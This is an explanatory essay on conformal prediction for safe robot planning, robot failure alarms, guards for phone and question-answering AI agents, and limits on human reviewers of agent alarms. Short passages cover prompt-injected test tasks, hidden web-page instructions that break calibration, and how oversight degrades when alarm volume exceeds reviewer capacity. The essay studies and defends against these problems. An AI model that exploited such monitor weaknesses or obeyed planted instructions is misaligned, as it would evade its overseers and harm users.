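In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) start with a neural network that forecasts each pedestrian's position at each future step. They run it on recorded scenes not used to train it and measure how far each forecast was from the pedestrian's real position. Split conformal prediction turns these errors into a radius for each step. The planner uses model predictive control, which means it plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again with new forecasts.

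Suppose the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and the radius around a pedestrian's forecast position two seconds ahead is 1.2 metres. The planner then keeps the car at least 1.7 metres from the forecast position. If the pedestrian is within 1.2 metres of the forecast, the car is at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian, whatever the direction of the forecast error.

A person's position at one step depends on the step before, so single steps are not exchangeable, and the calibration cases are whole recorded scenes. If the permitted error is 5 per cent, the car keeps its distance from people throughout the trip with at least 95 per cent probability. This holds if new scenes resemble the recorded ones, the car's driving does not affect how people walk, and the planner finds an allowed path at every step.

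Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner in a driving simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians. The planner broke the distance rule in 1 of 100 runs. The exact upper bound for one failure in 100 trials is 4.7 per cent, so the result supports the promised 5 per cent limit without relying on the theorem, which does not quite apply here. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the researchers divided the permitted error among only 30, which guarantees 90 per cent over a full run instead of 95. They also used the smallest of several calibrated radii for each forecast distance, and let the planner violate the constraint, with a penalty, when it could not be met.

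### Twenty steps at once

The region has to hold at every step of the plan, and the simplest way to achieve this is to divide the permitted error equally among the steps. If the permitted error is 5 per cent over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25 per cent, so each region needs 99.75 per cent coverage. With n calibration trajectories, a finite radius requires (n + 1) × 0.0025 to be at least 1, so n must be at least 399. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest prediction error recorded at that step, so a single pedestrian who moves unusually can determine it. A plan with 60 steps would need at least 1,199 trajectories.

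In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) give each trajectory a single score, its largest error over the whole horizon, so they don't have to divide the 0.05 error probability among the time steps. A finite bound then requires (n + 1) × 0.05 ≥ 1, where n is the number of calibration trajectories, so 19 trajectories are enough for any number of steps.

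The errors have to be normalised first, because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. If errors are typically 0.1 metres at the first step and 1 metre at the twentieth, the largest raw error nearly always comes from the end. A threshold calibrated on that error, say 2 metres, would then apply to every step, including the first, an eighth of a second away. Dividing each error by the typical size for its step and calibrating the largest ratio might instead give a threshold of 2, which means a radius of 0.2 metres at the first step and 2 metres at the last. Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the scaling to make the threshold as small as possible.

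The scaling needs its own data in addition to the 19 calibration points. Nineteen is also only the minimum for marginal coverage. A manufacturer that wants 95 per cent confidence that its one calibration gives 95 per cent coverage needs at least 59 points.

Dividing the allowed error among the steps also makes the regions larger. If forecast errors in each direction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a circle with 95 per cent coverage has a radius of 0.73 metres. Dividing the 5 per cent error among 20 steps requires 99.75 per cent coverage at each step, which increases the radius to 1.04 metres and doubles the area. Whether a single score allows a smaller radius depends on how forecast errors at different steps are related. It would still need 1.04 metres if they were independent, but 0.73 metres would be enough if a pedestrian strayed equally from the forecast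 at every step. Real pedestrians are probably closer to the second case, since someone who turns unexpectedly is away from the forecast position at every later step, and dividing the error counts that one surprise up to 20 times.

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the methods on simulated pedestrians, using 50 trajectories to set the scaling and 596 for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the regions from the single score covered 95.6 per cent of trajectories on average, while those from the divided error covered 99.5 per cent but were much larger. The difference was smaller for forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude, where very large errors were rarer.

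*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the region an ellipse instead of a circle, because forecast errors can be larger in one direction than another. An ellipse that extends 1 metre forward and back along a person's path and 0.4 metres to each side has 40 per cent of the area of a circle with a 1-metre radius.

### When the car changes how people walk

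A pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car does not affect how pedestrians move, which they consider approximately true if it drives conservatively. But a smaller prediction region lets the car pass closer and faster, and people may react to that. If they do, the recordings used to calibrate the region no longer describe their behavior. Recalibrating after every change does not solve this, because the newest data were always recorded under the previous plan.

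Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, update the plan and the region in turn. They start with a radius r wide enough to be safe, run the resulting plan many times, and calculate the radius q that would have been enough. The next radius has to cover q plus any change in people's behaviour that the new plan could cause:

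new radius = q + κ × |new radius − r|.

Here κ is how many metres forecast errors could grow when the radius changes by one metre and the plan changes with it. The new radius appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

In one experiment, a simulated drone flew among five others, with κ set to 0.6 and a starting radius of 8 metres. A radius of 1.31 metres would have been enough in the first runs, but a sudden cut to that value could have changed the other drones' behaviour too much. The update rule therefore reduced the radius only to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, it was down to about 1 metre.

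With high confidence over the data from each round, the next plan keeps the car a safe distance from people with at least the target probability. The proof assumes a known safe starting radius, a limit on how strongly people react to the car, and a planner whose path changes smoothly with the radius. The formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one third. The plan is fixed for a whole episode, so the car does not respond to what it detects along the way.

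In the experiment with a car and a pedestrian, each round had 1,000 runs and the coverage target was 90 per cent. The radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target. When the researchers recalibrated each round without correcting for people's reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once and never updated, gave paths that scored better on the planner's objective, but its coverage also collapsed.

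The drone experiment is weaker evidence. All the methods avoided collisions, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones' training in collision avoidance. The experiment used a κ of 0.6, which is above the limit for the convergence proof, although the radius did converge. The researchers calibrated a radius for each of the five drones separately and used the largest, which guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each drone but only 50 per cent for all five together. Measured coverage stayed above 90 per cent.

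The biggest difficulty is finding a usable limit on people's reactions to the car. The paper gives a general formula, which takes its numbers from the equations of the simulated pedestrian, but nobody has these equations for real pedestrians. Even if the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres, the formula allows the pedestrian's path to shift by about 190 metres for each metre per second of change in the car's velocity. In the simulation, the car can push the pedestrian at most 5 metres during the five-second plan. The formula's limit is so loose that it would make κ far greater than 1. The paper also allows users to estimate the limit from data, which gives usable values, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

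### Adjusting the region while driving

Another approach is to make no assumption about people and correct the regions as errors come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate αₜ and update it after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

errₜ is 1 if the region missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. The next region uses αₜ₊₁ as its permitted error, so a miss makes it wider and a hit makes it slightly narrower. With α at 10 per cent, nine hits reverse the change in αₜ caused by one miss. If αₜ falls below zero, the region becomes infinite and cannot miss while αₜ stays negative.

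Adaptive conformal inference guarantees that the average miss rate approaches the target α however people behave, including when they react to the car. After T steps, the two differ by at most (m + γ)/(γT), where γ is the learning rate, α₁ is the starting value of the adjusted target, and m is the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 in their experiments. With that value and an α₁ of 0.1, the bound is 181/T, so getting within one percentage point of the target takes up to 18,100 steps, or about half an hour at ten steps a second.

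The guarantee does not limit when misses occur. Suppose a delivery robot updates its regions ten times a second with these settings. A group of people wait at a kerb for 90 seconds and barely move, so all 900 regions contain them. Each hit raises αₜ by 0.0005 and shrinks the regions. By the end of the wait, αₜ has risen from 0.1 to 0.55, and the regions are only wide enough for 45 per cent of past errors. This makes misses more likely when the group steps into the road, and the next 100 regions all miss. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which brings it back to 0.1. The miss rate over the 1,000 steps is 10 per cent, as guaranteed, but the regions were wrong for ten seconds while people were crossing in front of the robot.

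A step size of 0.05 would limit any run of misses to 23, or 2.3 seconds, but Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps can make the method swing between regions that are too small and too large. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods, and the user doesn't need to know how fast conditions change. These bounds help with slow changes, such as a pavement filling up over an hour, but a person who suddenly steps off a kerb can still cause a miss.

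A prediction that misses a pedestrian's actual position doesn't always lead to a collision, since the pedestrian may be on the far side of the street. But misses are most likely when people do something unexpected, and people near a vehicle may do so in response to it. The average miss rate over a day's driving is therefore a poor guide to the risk at a crossing.

### A safety filter that learns from its mistakes

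*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the same update to decide when a vehicle should abandon its task and move to safety. Its method, ACoFi, relies on a learned safety value, which should be positive where the vehicle can still avoid a collision and negative where it no longer can. A task policy drives towards the goal, and a safe policy takes the action with the highest safety value.

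Before each step, the filter predicts a safety value for the task policy's action. After the step, it recalculates the value from the new camera image and records any overestimate. Adaptive conformal inference turns past overestimates into a margin. If the predicted value minus the margin is too low, the safe policy takes over. After too many overestimates, the margin becomes infinite, and the safe policy takes over regardless of the prediction.

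In the long run, the margin is too small on at most a fraction α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee", and they do not certify that the safe policy is safe. The prediction and the later check also come from the same learned model, so if the model cannot detect a certain kind of obstacle, both values will be high, the recorded error will be zero, and the margin will not grow.

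The ACoFi experiments used a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, with only camera images as input. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. A step counts as unsafe when its learned safety value is negative, so the number of unsafe steps is not a count of collisions.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
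| Task policy alone | 287 | none | 5.9 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 50% | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi was much safer than the fixed threshold by this measure and used the safe policy about as often. Most of the improvement was already present at α = 50 per cent, where the guarantee is almost useless, so the adaptive margin seems to help for reasons that the theorem does not explain. Both filters also made the car miss more than three quarters of its goals. In a simpler simulation with randomly disturbed speed and steering, unsafe steps fell from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, and the car reached all its goals in every run.

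### When every path is blocked

In a crowd, the regions can overlap until no path is left, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports earlier arguments that a robot can freeze even with exact forecasts of everyone's path, unless it also models how people make room for it. Assuming that the car does not affect pedestrians can therefore make a passable crowd seem impassable. It can also make a region too small when people react badly to the car.

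Adaptive regions are especially prone to this because they can become infinite. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, simulated a robot walking against a flow of eight pedestrians. In ten runs, a planner that treated adaptive regions as strict limits took 102 seconds on average and never reached its goal within the time allowed. CoCoNav took 39 seconds on average and succeeded in nine of ten runs, without a collision.

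CoCoNav first plans a path that treats the regions as penalties instead of strict limits, so the planner always returns a path. It then checks that path against the full regions. If the path fails, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or turning while braking, and uses one that passes. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

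The guarantee includes that record. The long-run share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most the permitted miss rate, plus the share of steps on which it failed to track a pedestrian, plus the share on which it had no certified action. If these are 5, 1 and 4 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent. A start-up term is added to this limit and shrinks very slowly. If the tuning constant in its formula is 1, the term still adds 11 percentage points after a million steps.

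The experiments are too small to show how safe the robot is. In another comparison with eight pedestrians, the strict planner reached its goal in two of ten runs and collided in one. The version with CoCoNav's calibration and checking reached the goal in all ten runs but collided in two. Two collisions in ten runs are compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Guo and colleagues have also run the system on a four-legged robot.

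A planner can also avoid being left without an acceptable path by keeping its earlier plan valid. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) calibrates the largest normalised error over every pair of forecast time and target time. With the chosen probability, a pedestrian's position at a given moment then lies inside all the regions forecast for that moment. The vehicle needs to avoid only one of these regions, so a path that was clear when the planner chose it remains acceptable after the forecasts change.

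Braking may not be a safe fallback for every machine. A car that stops in a junction can be hit from behind, and a robot that balances on a ball has to lean before it can slow down. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) therefore limits the planned acceleration to what the robot's balance controller will allow, and softens the constraints around people's predicted positions so that the planner always finds a path. Conformal regions removed the collisions in 30 simulated crossings, which bounds the collision rate at 9.5 per cent if the crossings were independent. Some collisions remained in a longer run.

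An operator can use the record of steps without a certified action to decide where a vehicle may go. If most of those steps occur at one crossing at school closing time, the vehicle can slow down well before the crossing or take another route at that hour. Widening the regions there would only leave the vehicle with fewer paths.

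## Robots and software agents that stop and ask a person

A robot in a kitchen can ask someone what to do, whereas a car that finds every path blocked has to brake or wait. Each question takes up the person's time, so the robot should ask only when it has a good reason to. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

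### Which bowl?

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The probability of a step's full text would be a poor measure of confidence because it depends heavily on the step's length.

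The model's confidence may be badly wrong, so Ren and colleagues calibrate it on 400 scenes. For each scene they label the correct option and record the model's confidence in it. For a success rate of 85 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction would sort the 400 numbers from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the cut-off. Ren and colleagues want to be 99 per cent sure that their one calibration set achieves that rate, so they lower the cut-off to the 357th number. Vovk described this kind of guarantee.

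In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cut-off, say 0.12. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one and less than 0.10 to each of the others, two options remain and the robot asks which is right. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl, the model might give that option 0.94, leaving only one option, and the robot would act without asking.

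The person picks the correct option if the robot offers it and otherwise stops the robot. The plan fails only when the correct option is missing from the set, which should happen in at most 15 per cent of scenes. Some of these failures are harmless because the person stops the robot, but they are dangerous when only one wrong option remains and the robot carries it out.

The 15 per cent error target is a share of all scenes, including those where the robot asks for help. In a kitchen experiment with this target, the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of scenes and acted alone in the other 33 per cent. The guarantee would still hold if nearly half of the unassisted actions were wrong, because those errors would occur in only 15 per cent of all scenes. The error rate among unassisted actions therefore also matters to someone worried about the metal bowl.

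### From one step to a whole task

Most tasks have several steps, and each step changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, as the path planners calibrate on whole scenes. A task's score is the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step. If the confidences over three steps are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the score is 0.35. Any cut-off up to 0.35 keeps the correct option at every step, so the robot can use one cut-off for the whole task without dividing the permitted error among the steps.

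The calibration tasks follow the correct action at each step. A new task stays comparable to them as long as the set contains the correct option and the person chooses it, because this keeps the robot on the correct path. Labelling 400 tasks took about four hours.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, which the instructions revealed only in part. The target success rate was 75 per cent. They ran 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with Simple Set, a comparison method that also asks for help. Simple Set uses the model's probabilities without adjustment, adding options from most to least likely until their total probability passes a set level. The researchers tuned that level to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

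| Method | Plans correct | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | none | none |

KnowNo met its target with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still needed a person in 46 of 50 tasks, so a user could rarely leave it unattended. The number of questions depends on the language model. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content, planning success in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87 per cent but the rate of questions rose from 67 to 86 per cent. Both models are now old, and a better one should lead to fewer questions.

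The guarantee covers the plan. It assumes that the arm can carry out the plan and that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly. In the kitchen, 87 per cent of plans were correct, but the robot completed only about 75 per cent of tasks, ten percentage points below the target.

The guarantee also assumes that the helper never makes a mistake. In the sorting task, the robot asked about 1.7 questions per task. If the helper answered 5 per cent of them wrongly, the success rate could fall by almost nine percentage points. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration, which would require recording how real people answer.

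### Alarms that limit false alarms

KnowNo needs a short list of options. Vision-language-action policies don't produce one, because they turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motion. According to *SAFE* (2025), these policies succeed on 80 to 90 per cent of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent of new ones. The paper describes an alarm, also called SAFE, that stops the robot or calls a person when a run seems to be failing.

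SAFE uses the policy's internal activations, the numbers that its last layer computes before it produces a motion. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks, turns them into a risk score at each moment in less than a millisecond. In one version the score is a running total, so it rises even when all goes well, and a fixed threshold would eventually stop a good run. The researchers therefore use a threshold that changes over time and equals, at each moment, the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin. They set the margin so that a new successful run has, for example, a 90 per cent probability of staying below the threshold from start to finish.

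This limits false alarms to 10 per cent of successful runs but puts no limit on missed failures. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs succeed. A detector that produced random scores would meet the guarantee, with 60 false alarms, but would catch only 40 of the 400 failures. A good detector might catch 320 with the same number of false alarms. The paper describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence" of 90 per cent, which is misleading because only 40 per cent of the random detector's alarms would be right, the same as the share of runs that fail.

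A laboratory could limit missed failures by calibrating on failed runs instead. With 19 failed runs, it could record the highest score in each and set a constant threshold at the second lowest of these scores. By the ranking argument, a new failure of the same kind would escape detection with a probability of at most 10 per cent. This threshold would not limit the number of false alarms. Whatever the threshold, a laboratory can keep both errors low only if the scores separate good runs from bad ones.

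The usual measure of a failure detector is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On simulated tasks not seen in training, SAFE's two versions averaged 77 and 78 per cent, and the best alternative averaged 74. On a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, no detector exceeded 64 per cent on unseen tasks. That is too low for an arm that works near people if the alarm is the main protection.

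When the researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, false alarms also exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

### New conditions and earlier warnings

A cluttered table or a reworded instruction can change the scores as much as a new task does. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add distracting objects, change the background or paraphrase the instruction, then run the policy again. They use the new runs both to train the detector and to set the threshold.

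The figures are F1 scores averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 10 to 90 per cent. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if most alarms are correct and the detector catches most failures. The robot policies are π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA.

| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
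| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting. But for π0 on the real arm, an alarm that went off on every run would have scored higher than either. More than half of those runs failed, so a constant alarm scores well on this measure even though nobody could use it. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under conditions unlike the ones they created.

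The timing of an alarm also matters. SAFE's training labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the time before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead marks the moment when the robot first clearly goes off course. A person has to inspect a run frame by frame to find that moment, so *FailureSpot* first trains the detector on rough signs of trouble in the planned motions, such as consecutive plans that conflict or an arm that hardly moves. A person then labels only the runs for which the detector's predictions are least certain, which make up 15 per cent of the runs on familiar tasks.

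For π0 on unseen tasks, FailureSpot separated failing moments from normal ones with an area under the curve of 90.5 per cent, compared with 76.6 for SAFE. At its most accurate setting, its alarm came on average slightly before the marked moment. FailureSpot did not improve on SAFE for OpenVLA on unseen tasks, perhaps because OpenVLA plans one motion at a time and so produces no overlapping plans to compare. Ma and colleagues leave for future work whether an earlier alarm lets anyone save the task.

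### Is the alarm worth acting on?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this in simulation. They ran 1,562 episodes with two robot policies and saved the complete state of the robot and policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then launched 128,340 alternative continuations from the saved states. In some, the policy carried on. In others, the robot first ran a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, let go of any object and drew back. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success in the remaining time was at least 50 per cent.

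In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, 66 episodes failed. Only 14 of them contained any state from which carrying on would probably have worked, and the last such state typically came at step 44 of 220. Adding the recovery script as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, there would have been no good response even to a perfectly timed alarm. With a deliberately weakened policy, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

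An alarm can still save time by stopping a doomed attempt so that the robot can start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured all costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth of one. They then worked out what share of successful runs an alarm can interrupt before it does more harm than good:

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures per success × share of failures caught × cost saved per catch) / cost of a false alarm.

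One simple monitor sounds an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for some time. In 1,000 runs, about 137 fail and 863 succeed, and the monitor catches 121 of the failures. It catches them late, at step 133 on average, so each catch saves only 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total of about 11 resets. A false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and do the task again. Nine false alarms would therefore cancel the saving, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. The researchers had tuned the monitor to a 5 per cent rate, but on new episodes the rate was 7.25 per cent, which means 63 false alarms and 78 wasted resets.

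Even for an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of detection and timing. On cost, none of the 15 was shown to be better than never intervening. The standard measures partly reflected how long the runs lasted. Every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

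The result depends on failures doing little harm in this simulation, where all 262 were timeouts and nothing broke. In the example with 1,000 runs, the monitor would break even if each alarm on a failing run also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset. Dropping a glass could easily do more damage than that, and injuring someone certainly would. Alarms also do better when failures are common. With weakened policies, a detector modelled on SAFE did better than never intervening in three of six tests. Before installing an alarm, a factory should therefore do the calculation with its own failure rate and damage costs, and a false-alarm rate measured on its own tasks.

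### A phone agent's next tap

Software agents can do harm with a single tap, for example by sending money to the wrong person. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks each action a phone agent proposes before the phone carries it out. A model called the Guardian scores the action's risk, and the action goes ahead if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model chooses whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider the action, or abandon the task.

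Conformal risk control, which keeps an expected loss below a tolerance, sets the threshold. An action counts as a loss if it is harmful and the agent carries it out. With 1,075 labelled actions and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the threshold is the highest one that would have let through at most 52 harmful actions.

Feng and colleagues write that a tolerance of 1 per cent means no more than 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Their formula guarantees less, because the limit is a share of all cases, as KnowNo's 15 per cent is, and so includes the actions that the system blocks. A tolerance also gives no protection if it is higher than the share of proposed actions that are harmful. If that share is 0.5 per cent, a 1 per cent tolerance would allow the agent to carry out every proposed action. If a task takes 20 actions, a 1 per cent tolerance per action could allow harm in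 as many as one task in five.

The researchers wrote 150 phone tasks that involve harm, such as a request to misuse an app or a message with planted instructions, and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, CORA intervened correctly in 80 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the phone agent AutoGLM without it. But the rate of harmful actions was 4.4 per cent with CORA and 3.6 per cent for AutoGLM alone, so the experiment does not show that the more accurate interventions reduced harm. The rate of unnecessary interventions was 19 per cent on the harmful tasks and 0.4 per cent on the harmless ones. The formal guarantee does not extend to these tasks because the researchers wrote them separately from the calibration data.

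### Checking the whole run

An agent that answers questions may look up the wrong document and still write a convincing answer. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore scores the complete run, from the first search to the final answer. It combines the risk scores of the steps as if they failed independently. With scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, the run's score is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.32. If the run's score exceeds the threshold, the system searches again, declines to answer or calls in a person.

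Conformal risk control sets the threshold, using whole runs as the calibration cases. The guarantee limits the share of all runs that the system accepts even though at least one step failed.

Two tests based on a public set of reading questions made the right passage harder to find after calibration. The tolerance was 8 per cent.

| Test | What the system scores | Accepted failures | Overall intervention rate |
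|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a supporting passage | Final answer only | 31.7% | 45% |
| Finding a supporting passage | Whole run | about 0% | 69% |
| Search, answer and check | Final answer only | 12.2% | 59% |
| Search, answer and check | Whole run | 1.0% | 58% |

In the first test, the system intervened in more than two thirds of runs and accepted almost no failures, although the tolerance allowed 8 per cent. A user would probably prefer fewer interruptions. In the second test, scoring the whole run removed most of the accepted failures without adding interventions, which strongly supports scoring whole runs. A simpler version that scored whole runs but did not adapt to the changed conditions did just as well in both tests, so the benefit comes from scoring all the steps rather than from adapting.

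All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Someone who manipulates the inputs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, violates that assumption.

### Two thousand alarms a day

A person has to answer each alarm, so the workload is the number of actions multiplied by the alarm rate and by the time each alarm takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions but 10,000 in a million.

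Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 200 are harmful. A detector catches 160 of these and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the harmless actions. It therefore raises about 2,160 alarms a day, of which 7 per cent are real. If a person needs three minutes to review each alarm, the reviews take 108 hours a day, so the company needs 18 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms.

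With only ten reviewers, the team can spend three minutes on each of 1,200 alarms and leave the other 960 unread, or spend 100 seconds on every alarm. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition for keeping up as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers detect fewer errors, whether they skip some outputs or rush through all of them.

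Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In its model, the reviewer tires as the number of actions to review increases, and safety is highest when the system sends only some of its actions. The result comes from the model, not from a study of real reviewers.

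The company can also set the threshold according to how many reviewers it has. Ten reviewers can handle 1,200 alarms, or 0.6 per cent of the day's actions, so the threshold must be high enough to keep alarms below that rate. The detector will then miss more harmful actions. If it would miss too many, the company needs more reviewers, a better detector or fewer actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When alarms exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. The paper also suggests planting known errors among the alarms to check that reviewers still catch them.

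### When nobody answers in time

Waiting times become a problem well before reviewers reach full capacity. Suppose one reviewer takes three minutes per alarm on average and can therefore handle 20 an hour. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 12 minutes at 16 alarms an hour and 57 minutes at 19. At 20 or more, the queue grows without limit.

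Suppose a user can cancel a bank transfer for ten minutes. At 16 alarms an hour, the average wait for an operator is already longer than that, so if the agent made the transfer while it waited, the response would on average come too late to undo it. *SARC* (2026) therefore compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. Its rule is to refuse the action if no operator can respond within that time.

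Refusing by default is sensible for a payment, but a car that stops in a junction because nobody has answered can be a hazard. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis could cross junctions with dark traffic lights on their own but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stopped mid-ride across the city.

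The workload formula gives an average, but a shared cause can make every machine ask for help at once. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If each request took one minute, they could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. If a fault made every car ask twice in an hour, 1,800 requests would be unanswered at the end of that hour. An operator therefore has to plan for its worst hour, which calibration data from ordinary days will not contain.

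Waymo paused its service in the area during the power cut and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed with fewer confirmations. This shortens the queue but removes a human check in unusual conditions, so the company needs evidence that the cars handle dark signals safely on their own. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants step in, so outsiders cannot work out the normal load.

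## What people do when they are shown the uncertainty

A person who answers an alarm or a robot's question has to decide how far to trust the machine's suggestion. Designers often assume that an interval or a prediction set will help. The guarantee for KnowNo, the robot that asks which bowl to heat, holds only if the helper always picks the right option. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) measured what people do with such sets. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their plan before collecting data, but later replaced one data set and the planned statistical test.

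### Sets of varying length

The study had 450 participants, recruited online, with 50 for each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help. In the first task, people saw a household object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose its name from 20 options. In the second, they chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as an athlete or a company.

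Cresswell and colleagues compared three groups of people. The first had no help, the second always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the third saw a conformal prediction set, which was longer when the model was less confident. A longer list could help people more just by including the right answer more often, so the sets were calibrated to the same coverage as the lists of three. The second and third groups were told what that coverage was.

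In the table, the effect is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants.

| Task | Stated coverage | Average set size | Effect of sets compared with lists of three | Effect of sets compared with no help | Accuracy of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Names | 98% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 91% |

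People were more accurate with the sets than with the lists of three in every task, and all three differences were statistically significant. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59 per cent with sets and 55 per cent with lists. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

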